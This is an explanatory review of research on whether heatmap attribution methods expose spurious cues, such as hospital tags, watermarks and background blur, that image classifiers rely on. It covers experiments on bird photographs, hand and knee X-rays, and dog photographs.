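# Whether attribution methods reveal spurious cues the investigator does not already know about

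## What must go right for a heatmap to reveal an unsuspected cue

An attribution method scores each part of a model's input (a pixel, a region of an image, a word) by its importance to the model's output. For images, software usually shows the scores as a coloured picture called a heatmap, also known as a saliency map or attribution map. One important use of these scores is auditing, which means looking for signs that a model bases its answers on something it should not. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a machine-learning engineer who receives a trained neural network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and will soon go into use at a hospital. The network relies on a hospital tag that appears in some of the images, but the engineer does not know this, and nobody has told her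 to look for tags. The question is whether she can find the defect using heatmaps.

The tag is a spurious cue, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. As Adebayo and colleagues point out, deciding that a feature is spurious takes knowledge of the subject, since nothing in the data distinguishes a tag from a symptom if both predict the diagnosis. Other spurious cues researchers have found include image textures, background artefacts, infrequent words and clinical heuristics, according to *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026). Accuracy figures often don't reveal that a model relies on such a cue, because test data from the same source usually contain it too. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge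 for current interpretability methods.

A cue can sit in the training data without the model making any use of it. Reliance means that the cue changes what the model does, and Adebayo and colleagues measure it by intervention. They take inputs that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to the cue class, which is the output class that went with the cue in training. They add the cue and count how often the answer switches:

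spurious score = P(model outputs the cue class on x with the cue added, given that it did not output the cue class on x)

A counterfactual test adds or removes a suspected cue and measures the change in the model's output. A score near 1 means that the cue alone is nearly always enough to change the model's answer. The test needs no heatmap, but somebody must already have thought of the cue. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) justifies using attribution on the grounds that investigators cannot anticipate every artefact in almost any real dataset. If they could, they could compare images with and without each one.

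Two kinds of experiment follow from this. In a known-cue test, the investigator knows the cue and checks whether the attribution marks it. In an unknown-cue test, the investigator, or the numerical measure that stands in for one, has no information about which cue to look for. This is the engineer's situation. An attribution method must pass known-cue tests to be useful to her, but passing mostly shows that it can do what a counterfactual test would do more directly.

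### How the methods compute their scores

The simplest score is the input gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) took the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, so a pixel scores highly if a tiny change in it would change the class score a lot. These maps look speckled. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) reduced the speckle by adding random noise to copies of the image and averaging their gradient maps, and found little further change beyond 50 copies.

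Gradients can miss a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a function of one variable, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit even though it alone produced the output. A gradient heatmap could miss a tag in the same way if the tag pushes the class score to its ceiling. The paper's method, Integrated Gradients, accumulates gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image. It then multiplies each pixel's accumulated gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, and the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the two ends. Because of this multiplication, a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline, whatever the model does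 with it.

Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation alter the backward pass, the computation that runs from the class score back to the pixels. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues proposed Guided Backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). It drops negative values at each rectified linear unit (a unit that outputs zero for any negative input) and so keeps the signals that raise the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the prediction score back layer by layer until it reaches the input. Sundararajan and colleagues describe it as replacing gradients with larger steps measured from a baseline, which gets it past flat regions like the one above.

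*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on a coarser scale. It uses the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer. Each map is a small grid (14 by 14 in the networks named in the paper) that records where in the image the layer responds to one feature. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted grids and keeps the positive part. The result is a blurry map specific to one class.

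LIME and SHAP can work from a model's inputs and outputs alone. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), divides an image into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. It greys out random subsets of the patches, records the model's output each time and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the patches' scores. For text, LIME removes words instead. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Here the players are the model's input features. A feature's score is the average change in output when it switches from its baseline value to its actual value, taken over all the orders in which the features could switch.

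These procedures can disagree even about a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of zero for both and an input of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley calculation gives half to each, and they concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. Zhou and colleagues conclude more generally that each method computes a mathematical property of the model, and that showing the model relies on a feature takes separate evidence.

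### Why experimenters plant the cues

The direct way to get that evidence would be to apply a method to models in everyday use and count the share of their spurious cues it finds, but nobody has the full list of cues this requires. As Zhou and colleagues observe, cues in natural data that are unknown to the investigator are unknown to the evaluator too.

Without such a list, researchers judged heatmaps by how they looked. Smilkov and colleagues noted that they had no ground truth and judged their maps partly by visual coherence, meaning that highlights should fall on the object rather than the background. By that standard, a heatmap that accurately shows a model relying on the background is a bad one. Sundararajan and colleagues considered other tests, such as altering the highest-scoring pixels and measuring the drop in the class score. They turned to axioms because none of these tests could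 separate faults in the attribution method from faults in the model or from the effects of altering the image.

Experimenters can plant a cue by adding a feature to the training data, pairing it with one class and training a model on the result. They then know what a correct attribution should mark, while the viewer may not. They must still check that the model relies on the cue, because a network trained on X-rays with a timestamp that gives away the class might use only the medical signs. Zhou and colleagues scramble the labels so that a model cannot reach high accuracy without the planted cue. Adebayo and colleagues use the spurious score, counting a model as cue-reliant if it scores above 0.85 and as clean if it scores below 0.1 for every class and every planted cue. The clean models matter because an attribution can also produce a false alarm by marking a feature that the model does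 not rely on.

When researchers plant a cue, they know what a heatmap should reveal, but the test is somewhat less realistic. Planted cues tend to be simple and to appear with one class nearly every time, whereas a cue that entered a hospital's archive by accident may appear in few images and predict the diagnosis only weakly. How much this difference matters depends on what an investigator needs to discover a cue.

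### The steps of a discovery

Adebayo and colleagues say that practitioners typically inspect attributions one input at a time and form a hypothesis as they go. For the engineer to find the tag this way, several things have to happen on the same heatmap.

First, the image the investigator examines must contain the cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a case where it did not. The researchers planted a patch in the training data of a two-class image task, fine-tuned a network on that data, and applied Grad-CAM to a test image the network had misclassified. The heatmap could not show the patch because the test image had none. A model that relies on a cue makes some of its mistakes because the cue is missing, so although a model's mistakes are a sensible place to start, the heatmaps for some of them cannot reveal the cue.

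The heatmap must also explain the right output. A classifier computes a score for every class, and an attribution explains one of those scores, so if the tag was associated with severe arthritis in training, the engineer needs the heatmap for "severe". She will often get it by explaining the predicted class, because a model that relies on the tag tends to classify tagged images as severe. She won't get it if she asks about another class, for instance why the model gave the correct diagnosis a low score.

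The method must then mark the cue. Saturation can prevent this, as the one-variable function showed, and so can the kind of explanation the method produces. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME explains an image prediction by the presence or absence of superpixels, but the sepia tone covers the whole picture, so LIME cannot explain this prediction, however many images an investigator runs through it.

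Even when an attribution correctly marks a spurious cue, the viewer must still recognise it as a problem. Almost anyone would object if an attribution listed a patient's identification number among the reasons for a diagnosis, another example from Ribeiro and colleagues. A heatmap of an image is harder to interpret because it shows a location but no reason. Colour over the background could mean that the model uses the blur there, the texture, or an object that belongs in the scene. Sundararajan and colleagues show a butterfly whose heatmap includes the leaf beneath it, and they note that such context may contribute legitimately to the prediction. Scattered highlights are also hard to interpret, since Smilkov and colleagues could not say in advance whether the speckle in gradient maps reflects the network's workings or is only noise.

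At this point the engineer only suspects that the model uses the tag, and she could be wrong. She still has to confirm it with a counterfactual test, by erasing the tag from some X-rays, pasting it into others and comparing the predictions. For text, *UNMASK* (2026) first adds a check that takes less work because it uses existing examples. It tests whether the model predicts the label associated with the cue more often on examples that contain the cue but have a different true label than on examples without the cue.

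Adebayo and colleagues allow for one other route, in which the engineer looks only at X-rays without tags and notices that something about the heatmaps is off. Their experiments, on X-rays and dog photographs with a tag, stripes or background blur, include a measure of whether this could work. The calculation below omits this route.

### How many heatmaps it takes

The chance of a discovery depends heavily on how often the cue comes up. None of the studies makes the following calculation; it is an illustration, and its values for the method and the viewer are assumptions. Let p be the share of inspected inputs that contain the cue and whose heatmap explains the cue class. Let h be the probability that the method marks the cue on such an input, and r the probability that the viewer recognises the mark as a problem. One heatmap then reveals the cue with probability phr. If heatmaps are independent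 of one another, n of them reveal it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − phr)^n

With a fairly good method (h = 0.8) and a viewer who recognises the problem half the time (r = 0.5), each heatmap has a 0.4% chance of exposing the cue if one inspected input in a hundred meets the first two conditions (p = 0.01). A viewer who inspects 50 heatmaps, an afternoon's work, has about an 18% chance of finding the cue, and needs about 750 for a 95% chance. If p is 0.5, which is closer to an experiment where half the images carry a watermark, 14 heatmaps are enough for a 95% chance.

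Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier used the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word occurs in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts belong to the atheism class. For an investigator who draws posts at random from similar data, p is therefore about 0.22.

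| p | Chance that 50 heatmaps reveal the cue | Heatmaps needed for a 95% chance | Chance with 50 heatmaps if half of all viewers never recognise the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18% | about 750 | 17% |
| 0.22 | 99% | 33 | 50% |
| 0.5 | over 99.99% | 14 | 50% |

The last column drops the assumption that each heatmap gives the viewer an independent chance to recognise the cue. That assumption favours the method and is unlikely to hold, because a viewer who does not think of background blur as something a model could exploit will miss it in every heatmap. Suppose instead that r = 0.5 means half of all viewers always recognise the cue and the other half never do. The probability of discovery is then r × (1 − (1 − ph)^n), which cannot exceed 50% for any number of heatmaps. The 750 heatmaps that gave a 95% chance of discovery under the original formula now give about 50%. The same problem affects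 h if a method marks some kinds of cue reliably and others, like the sepia tone, not at all.

Repetition can also help the viewer. A bright patch in the same corner of ten X-rays is harder to dismiss than a patch in one, so r may rise for a visible tag as she views more images. This helps only if the method marks the tag and she sees enough tagged images to notice the pattern.

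## Bird photographs with watermarks, blur and other planted changes

The calculation above assumed a value for how reliably a method marks a cue, and in 2021 Zhou and colleagues measured something close to this. They altered photographs of birds so that a neural network could classify them only by using the alteration, then calculated what share of each heatmap's total score fell on the altered area. This is a known-cue test because they already knew where the alteration was. They also ran tests on text with planted words.

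They chose bird species that are hard to tell apart by finding the four pairs that a ResNet-34 (a standard 34-layer image classifier) confused most often in CUB-200-2011, a public collection of bird photographs. They then gathered 1,200 new photographs of each of the eight species from Flickr. A ResNet-34 trained on the new photographs still often confused similar species. Of 100 test photographs of fish crows, it classified 40 correctly and labelled 37 as common ravens. The experiment imitates a case where a model does surprisingly well at a hard task and its developers later discover that it exploits an artefact of data collection.

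### Scrambling the labels

A network can ignore a planted cue, so a heatmap that leaves the cue unmarked may be correct. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to the dog and bird test from *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). They found that a network could reach high accuracy in that test from the animals alone.

Their solution is label reassignment. Each photograph keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the label of the other species. A model that uses only the original photograph then has an expected accuracy of at most

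p* = max(r, 1 − r)

At r = 0.5, each photograph's new label is random and unrelated to the bird. The researchers then add a change, such as a watermark, to every photograph whose new label is positive and leave the rest alone. The change is now the only feature that predicts the label, and it does so perfectly, so a network that classifies new photographs with high accuracy must be using it.

With scrambled labels, a model that ignored the planted change could in principle still reach high accuracy by luck. Zhou and colleagues use the binomial distribution to bound the probability of this. On a test set of 200 photographs, 100 per species, such a model would get 95% right with a probability of less than 1 in 10^43. High accuracy therefore shows that the model relies on the change, as the spurious score does for Adebayo and colleagues. Other pixels may still influence a model that is 95% accurate,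 but Zhou and colleagues consider this effect small and limited to the 5% or less of photographs that the model gets wrong.

Scrambling makes the test less realistic. In a hospital archive, the diagnosis does depend on the knee, so a network can combine medical signs with the tag. At r = 0.5, the network depends almost completely on the planted change, which should be the easiest case for an attribution method.

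### Which pixels should score highly

A change's effective region is the set of pixels it can alter. Zhou and colleagues use the joint effective region, which combines the regions of all the changes in a dataset, because a model can also use the absence of a cue. In their example, positive images have a watermark on the top edge and negative images have one on the bottom edge. A model could use only the top edge and classify an image as negative whenever that edge has no watermark. The correct heatmap for a negative image would then mark the empty top edge. A test that counted only the bottom edge, where the watermark is, would wrongly reject that heatmap.

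In the bird experiments, only the positive class receives a change, so the joint region is the region of that change. The researchers use the same region for photographs without the change, because its absence there indicates the negative label. The watermark appears at a random position inside a rectangle, and its region covers all the places where it could appear.

The measure, Attr%, is the share of the heatmap's total score that falls in the region F:

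Attr%(F) = (sum of |sᵢ| over the pixels in F) / (sum of |sᵢ| over all pixels)

The score of pixel i is sᵢ. The formula takes absolute values, so a negative score counts as much as a positive one of the same size. If the model uses nothing outside the region, Attr% should be close to 100%, however small the region is. A random heatmap spreads its score evenly on average, so its expected Attr% equals the region's share of the image. An Attr% of 50% would therefore be no better than random if the region covers half the photograph, but a strong result if it covers a twentieth.

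### The five changes and five methods

Each change imitates an artefact that might enter a dataset by accident. In one experiment, the researchers varied how visible each change was.

| Change | What it does to the photograph | Possible real cause | Range in the visibility experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Blurs everything outside a central circle | Camera motion or an artistic effect | Blur width (standard deviation) of 2 to 10 pixels |
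| Brightness | Dims a central circle, most strongly in the middle | Time of day or artificial light | Shift of 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Hue | Shifts the colours in a vertical stripe | Faulty conversion between colour encodings | Shift of 0.05 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Pixel noise | Gives random pixels in a vertical stripe random colours | Lossy compression or data lost in transmission | 2% to 10% of the stripe's pixels |
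| Watermark | Adds "IMG" in white and four random digits in black | A mark that credits the photographer or organisation | Font size of 7 to 15 pixels |

Zhou and colleagues tested the input gradient (which they call Gradient), SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. For SHAP they used GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from the network's gradients, with the 200 test photographs as the background for comparison. The SHAP results below may not hold for versions that use only a model's inputs and outputs.

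The main experiment used 100 models trained at r = 0.5. Each model learned to separate a random pair of similar species, with one of the five changes chosen at random.

### How much of the score fell in the right place

About 70 of the 100 models exceeded 95% accuracy, whereas a model that ignored the change would average 50%. Zhou and colleagues calculated Attr% only for the models above 95%. These average about 14 for each kind of change, so the comparisons between changes are less reliable than the overall result.

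Attr% should have been close to 100% for all of these models, but no method came consistently near it. SHAP did best, averaging 69% where the region covered 40% of the image. A random heatmap would score 40%, so SHAP got slightly less than halfway from random to perfect.

The other methods did worse. Most barely reached the random baseline, and some fell below it in certain cases, according to MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?*. The article puts that baseline at 50%, but in the paper it rises with the size of the region and is 50% only when the region covers half the image.

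The average for SHAP would be less impressive for a small cue. If a hospital tag covered 2% of an X-ray and its pixels again scored 3.3 times as much as the others, the tag would receive only about 6% of the total score. The ratio might well be higher, though, for a compact object like a tag than for a large blurred area.

Attr% can also make a heatmap seem worse than it would look to a viewer, so a low Attr% doesn't necessarily mean that the method is unlikely to mark the cue. Each photograph in these experiments has about 50,000 pixels (224 by 224), and faint speckle over most of them can add up to a large share of the total score. If a tag covers 2% of the image and receives 20% of the score, its pixels are on average about 12 times as bright as the rest. A viewer would probably see the tag at once, even though 80% of the score lies outside it.

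A more recent demonstration gives better results, apparently measured by where the heatmap peaks. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, adds a white 5-by-5-pixel square to the top-left corner of every training image of an automobile and to no image of a cat. On test images with the square, the gradient heatmap succeeds 96% of the time and Grad-CAM 100% of the time. This suggests that common methods can mark a small, high-contrast cue in a fixed position very reliably. It doesn't overturn the results of the bird experiments, because its images, cue and measure are different. The textbook adds that such tools can expose a shortcut "only if you know to check".

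### Differences between the changes

The methods marked some of the five changes better than others. SHAP's performance depended strongly on the kind of change and was best on watermarks. Zhou and colleagues ran three further experiments, and in each, SHAP on watermarks gave more sensible results than most other combinations of method and change.

The first of these followed the models during training. As accuracy on scrambled labels rises, a model must be relying more on the planted change, so Attr% should rise too. Attr% rose most consistently for SHAP on watermarks, while the increase was slight or noisy for the other combinations. An engineer therefore can't take similar heatmaps from two versions of a model as evidence that both rely on a cue to a similar degree.

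In the second, the researchers trained another 100 models, 20 for each kind of change, and varied the change's visibility while keeping its region fixed. If a model relies equally on a faint change and an obvious one, a good method should give both the same share of the score. Only SHAP on watermarks showed a consistent trend, giving larger text a larger share. The other combinations showed no consistent increase, which would be acceptable if their scores were high throughout, but they were not. Zhou and colleagues point out that people are likely to notice an obvious artefact when they look through the data, so attribution matters most for faint ones, and none of the methods met this need.

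The third experiment restored some of the link between the birds and the labels. The researchers trained 120 models, with r ranging from 0.5 to 1, on both similar species and easily distinguished ones such as the common tern and the fish crow. All the models exceeded 95% accuracy. When r is above 0.5, the model may use the bird as well as the planted change, so there is no single correct Attr%, and the paper uses the Shapley value to derive a minimum Attr% instead.

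The derivation treats the bird and the change as two players who earn accuracy together. With neither, a model gets 50% right. With the bird alone it gets at most r, and with the change it gets close to 100%, whether or not it also has the bird. If a is the accuracy from the bird alone, the Shapley value of the change is its average contribution over the two possible orders:

½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − a)]

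The players divide 0.5, the gain from 50% to 100% accuracy. The planted change's share of this gain is therefore 1.5 − a. Since a is at most r, the share is at least 1.5 − r. The change should get all the credit at r = 0.5, at least 80% at r = 0.7 and at least half at r = 1.

For watermarks, SHAP's Attr% clearly fell as r rose. Gradient also followed the predicted range for watermarks, but only on photographs that had one. For the other changes, the scores hardly varied with r. The similarity of the species also made no clear difference to the scores, although a network should rely more on the birds when the species look different.

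These mismatches are weaker evidence against the methods than the low scores at r = 0.5 are. The derivation divides accuracy over a whole dataset, whereas SHAP divides the model's output on one photograph. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the Shapley calculation gives a reasonable answer here, since it implies that the change alone is worth as much as the change and the bird together.

### Photographs without the watermark

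The methods consistently marked the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network searches for a watermark and gives the negative label by default if it doesn't find one. If so, no particular pixel would explain a negative answer. Methods that alter the image, such as LIME, have another problem because they can hide a watermark but can't easily add one. Heatmaps may therefore mislead people about why a model gave a negative answer.

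The textbook's results are more mixed. On images without the white square, the Grad-CAM heatmap still peaks in the empty corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the gradient heatmap. The square always appears in the same corner, whereas the watermark in the bird photographs moves around, which may explain part of the difference.

If Grad-CAM behaves this way on X-rays, the engineer might get a useful clue from an image without a tag, because a bright spot over an empty corner is hard to explain medically. She would still have to work out what the model normally detects there.

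### What an unsuspecting viewer would see

Zhou and colleagues calculated Attr% from regions they had outlined themselves, and nobody viewed the heatmaps in the experiment. An investigator who doesn't know the cue has no outline to compare the heatmap with. If a method barely favours the region even when the model depends on it almost completely, the heatmap is unlikely to draw the investigator's attention there.

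Even a perfect heatmap might not reveal some of the changes. The brightness change, for example, dims the centre of the photograph, which is often where the bird is. If a heatmap correctly marked the dimmed area, a viewer could conclude that the model uses the bird when it does not. This overlap is also a problem for Attr%, because a method that tends to mark birds regardless of what the model uses would score well on this change.

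Blur could mislead a viewer in a different way. Even a perfect heatmap would mark the area around the bird, so she could reasonably conclude that the model uses the bird's habitat. If she tested this by replacing a beach with a forest and blurring both, the predictions wouldn't change, and she might stop suspecting the background even though the model relies on its blur. A vertical stripe is a less natural shape, so she might question it if the heatmap followed its edges closely. A watermark is easier still to recognise because it is an object clearly separate from the bird. SHAP therefore does best on a cue that a person would also find easy to recognise, and its average of 69% probably overstates its value for finding the others.

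People may be unable to see some cues even when they look directly at them. Serena Booth, one of the paper's authors, told MIT News that a network could probably use an image's resolution, for example, though people may not perceive it. Medical images also contain such cues. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Puyol-Antón, Hammers and colleagues (2025) note that networks can classify sex and race from brain scans, while clinicians generally can't identify the features that would let them do so reliably. They criticise most attribution analyses for assuming that people can see the cue.

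The image experiments also do not test for false alarms, because they include no models that saw watermarks in training and learned not to use them. SHAP might mark a watermark partly because it is a conspicuous object with sharp edges, and the higher scores for larger text fit this explanation. But the scores also rose during training, when only the model changed, so they must depend partly on the model. *Feature salience* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by including training data in which half the images of each class have a watermark.

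### Later tests and the case for a dry run

The bird results date from 2021 and come from a single network architecture. There seems to be no direct replication with newer networks, although other researchers have used planted features in related ways. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) uses synthetic images to create models that rely on a planted feature fully, not at all or only under certain conditions. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) borrows from security research, where an attacker plants a trigger pattern in training data so that the pattern later controls the model's output. Some of these triggers are designed to be invisible, so they could test whether attribution methods reveal faint cues, for which they are most needed.

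Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before any real audit, developers train models that are certain to use a known feature and check that their chosen attribution method marks it. This would help the engineer with the knee X-rays reject a method that misses an obvious tag. It would help her less in deciding whether to trust a method that passes, because finding a tag is poor evidence that the method would find a slight shift in brightness, and she can only plant cues she has already thought of.

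## X-rays and dog photographs with a tag, stripes or background blur

Zhou and colleagues knew where each planted change was and outlined it before they scored a heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues studied the case where the investigator has no such outline. They trained some image classifiers that rely on a planted cue and others that do not, then compared their heatmaps on images with and without the cue. They conclude that the methods they tested are ineffective when the cue is unknown, especially when it is hard to see. Their measurements support part of this conclusion, but the measure they use for unknown cues is hard to interpret.

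### Cue-reliant and clean models

Two of the three datasets are medical. The first has 12,282 training X-rays of hands, from a 2017 competition run by the Radiological Society of North America. The model estimates bone age by sorting each hand into one of five stages, from infancy to after puberty. The second has 5,778 training X-rays of knees, which the model grades from 0 to 4 for arthritis. The third dataset has photographs of ten dog breeds, such as beagles and pugs. Adebayo and colleagues used a small six-layer network and the 50-layer ResNet-50.

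They planted three cues: a tag with the text "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. They call the tag and stripes visible and the blur non-visible, apparently because a viewer would hardly notice it.

Each cue is paired with a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appears on all the pre-puberty training images and on no others, and in the knee X-rays the cue is paired with grade 2. Unlike the bird networks, whose labels were fully scrambled, these networks can learn from the bones as well as the cue because the labels stay correct.

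The spurious score then separates the models. Suppose a hand model assigns 160 of the 200 untagged test images to a class other than pre-puberty, and the researchers paste the tag into those 160. A cue-reliant model must switch to pre-puberty on more than 136 of them (a score above 0.85), and a clean model on fewer than 16 (a score below 0.1).

These thresholds leave out models with scores between 0.1 and 0.85, which use the cue on some images and ignore it on others. A model that picked up a tag by accident could well be one of these. A "clean" model might still rely on some other cue that was in the X-rays from the start, and the spurious score would not detect this because nobody tested for it.

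Adebayo and colleagues trained five models of each kind, each starting from different random weights, and averaged the results.

### What the four measures compare

The researchers made heatmaps with the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They chose these methods because they had ranked highest in the spurious-cue tests of *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. Each of their four measures is the similarity between two heatmaps for the same image. Two use an ideal heatmap that marks only the cue.

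| Measure | One heatmap | The other heatmap | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD (known spurious signal detection) | Cue-reliant model, image with the cue | Ideal heatmap | High |
| CCM (cause for concern measure) | Cue-reliant model, image without the cue | Clean model, image without the cue | Low |
| FAM (false alarm measure) | Clean model, image with the cue | Cue-reliant model, image with the cue | Low |
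| FAM-GT (false alarm against the ground truth) | Clean model, image with the cue | Ideal heatmap | Low |

K-SSD applies only when the cue is known, because drawing the ideal heatmap requires knowing the cue. CCM is meant to represent the unknown-cue case, in which the investigator sees only images without the cue. If a cue-reliant model's heatmaps for these images look just like a clean model's, she can't tell from them that the model relies on the cue.

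That is only one way of not knowing the cue. An engineer who has never thought about tags may still come across tagged X-rays, especially if the archive is full of them. K-SSD then applies to the heatmap on her screen, but none of the four measures covers whether she would see anything wrong with it. The same paper includes a user study that does.

### How to read the similarity scores

For attribution methods, Adebayo and colleagues measure similarity with SSIM, the structural similarity index, which scores how alike two pictures look. In its standard form, the calculation moves a small window over both pictures and computes at each position

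SSIM = [(2m₁m₂ + K₁)(2c + K₂)] / [(m₁² + m₂² + K₁)(v₁ + v₂ + K₂)]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average brightness of the two pictures inside the window, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances. The covariance c is large when the same pixels are bright in both pictures. The small constants K₁ and K₂ prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and it is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

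The paper treats scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. It justifies this scale by the scores of unrelated pictures, which are below 0.00023 for two images of random noise and below 0.005 for natural images.

Heatmaps may need a different scale, because large parts of them can be blank. In a window where both heatmaps are blank, every term in the formula except the constants is zero, so the result is 1 and the shared blank area counts as perfect agreement. If a tag covers 2% of an X-ray, the ideal heatmap is blank over the other 98%, and a completely blank heatmap would score above 0.9 against it.

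Real heatmaps are seldom that empty, and even faint speckle lowers the score sharply. Still, a moderate score doesn't prove that a heatmap marks the tag. A method that leaves most of the picture dark also has an advantage over one that produces speckle. The paper does not report how a blank or random heatmap scores against the ideal one.

Two heatmaps can have a moderate SSIM without agreeing on which pixels matter. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022), compared gradient heatmaps for small pictures of clothes from two networks, one trained on clothes and the other on handwritten digits. Their SSIM was 0.70, at the top of the moderate range, but the correlation between their rankings of the pixels by importance was only 0.0013.

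### Results with the tag

For the input gradient on hand X-rays, the cue-reliant model's heatmap of a tagged X-ray has a moderate similarity of 0.65 to the ideal heatmap (K-SSD). The clean model does not use the tag, yet its heatmap of the same X-ray scores 0.56 against the same ideal (FAM-GT). Reliance on the tag therefore raises the score by only 0.09, so the K-SSD score alone is not enough to show that the method marks the tag.

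The two models' heatmaps are again moderately similar on X-rays with the tag (FAM 0.51) and less similar on X-rays without it (CCM 0.37).

Adebayo and colleagues report the following averages for the tag, with standard errors of at most 0.035. Chance variation is therefore a smaller problem than deciding what the scores mean.

| Task and method | K-SSD | FAM-GT | FAM | CCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
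| Bone age: input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Bone age: SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Bone age: Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Bone age: Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Knee: input gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Knee: SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Knee: Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Knee: Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
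| Dogs: input gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Dogs: SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Dogs: Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Dogs: Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

According to the paper, the K-SSD scores are evidence that the methods can mark a visible cue, and the FAM-GT scores, all above 0.4, are evidence that the methods also mark the tag when the model does not rely on it.

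The gap between K-SSD and FAM-GT is largest for Integrated Gradients on hand X-rays, at 0.21, and is 0.01 for SmoothGrad on knee X-rays. It is negative for the input gradient on dog photographs, so the clean model's heatmaps match the ideal better than those of the model that depends on the tag. An investigator who saw a mark over the tag in a dog photograph would have almost no basis for deciding whether the model depends on the tag.

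The high FAM-GT scores have two possible explanations. The methods may really highlight the tag in clean models, perhaps because its letters have sharp edges. Or the scores may come largely from blank areas that the heatmap shares with the ideal one, in which case some of the K-SSD score comes from them too. The averages don't distinguish between these explanations, so the paper's findings about false alarms and about the methods' success on a known tag are both less certain than they look.

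The clean models also appear to have trained on unaltered images, so the tag would have been new to them. A model that saw tags in training and learned to ignore them might produce different heatmaps.

Guided Backpropagation has the highest K-SSD on every task, but it also has the highest FAM-GT, FAM and CCM. Its heatmaps change little between a cue-reliant model and a clean one. Another experiment in Adebayo's thesis suggests why. It replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the top layer, and Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps hardly changed when the higher layers were randomized. A method this insensitive to what a network has learned can highlight the tag clearly without showing whether the network uses it.

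### Results with blur and stripes

K-SSD scores are much lower with blur than with the tag. On hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues report in an appendix that scores range from 0.65 to 0.81 with the tag and from 0.13 to 0.21 with blur. Scores fall similarly on the other two tasks.

| Task and method | K-SSD | FAM | CCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age: input gradient | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Bone age: SmoothGrad | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
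| Bone age: Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Bone age: Guided Backpropagation | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Knee: input gradient | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Knee: SmoothGrad | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Knee: Integrated Gradients | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Knee: Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Dogs: input gradient | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Dogs: SmoothGrad | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Dogs: Integrated Gradients | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
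| Dogs: Guided Backpropagation | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

A cue-reliant model's heatmap is closer to the ideal heatmap than to the clean model's in all 12 rows for the tag (K-SSD exceeds FAM), but always closer to the clean model's for blur. On a blurred hand X-ray, for example, the gradient heatmap of a model that depends on the blur scores 0.48 against a clean model's heatmap and 0.21 against the ideal one. Even an investigator who suspected blur would get little help from such a heatmap.

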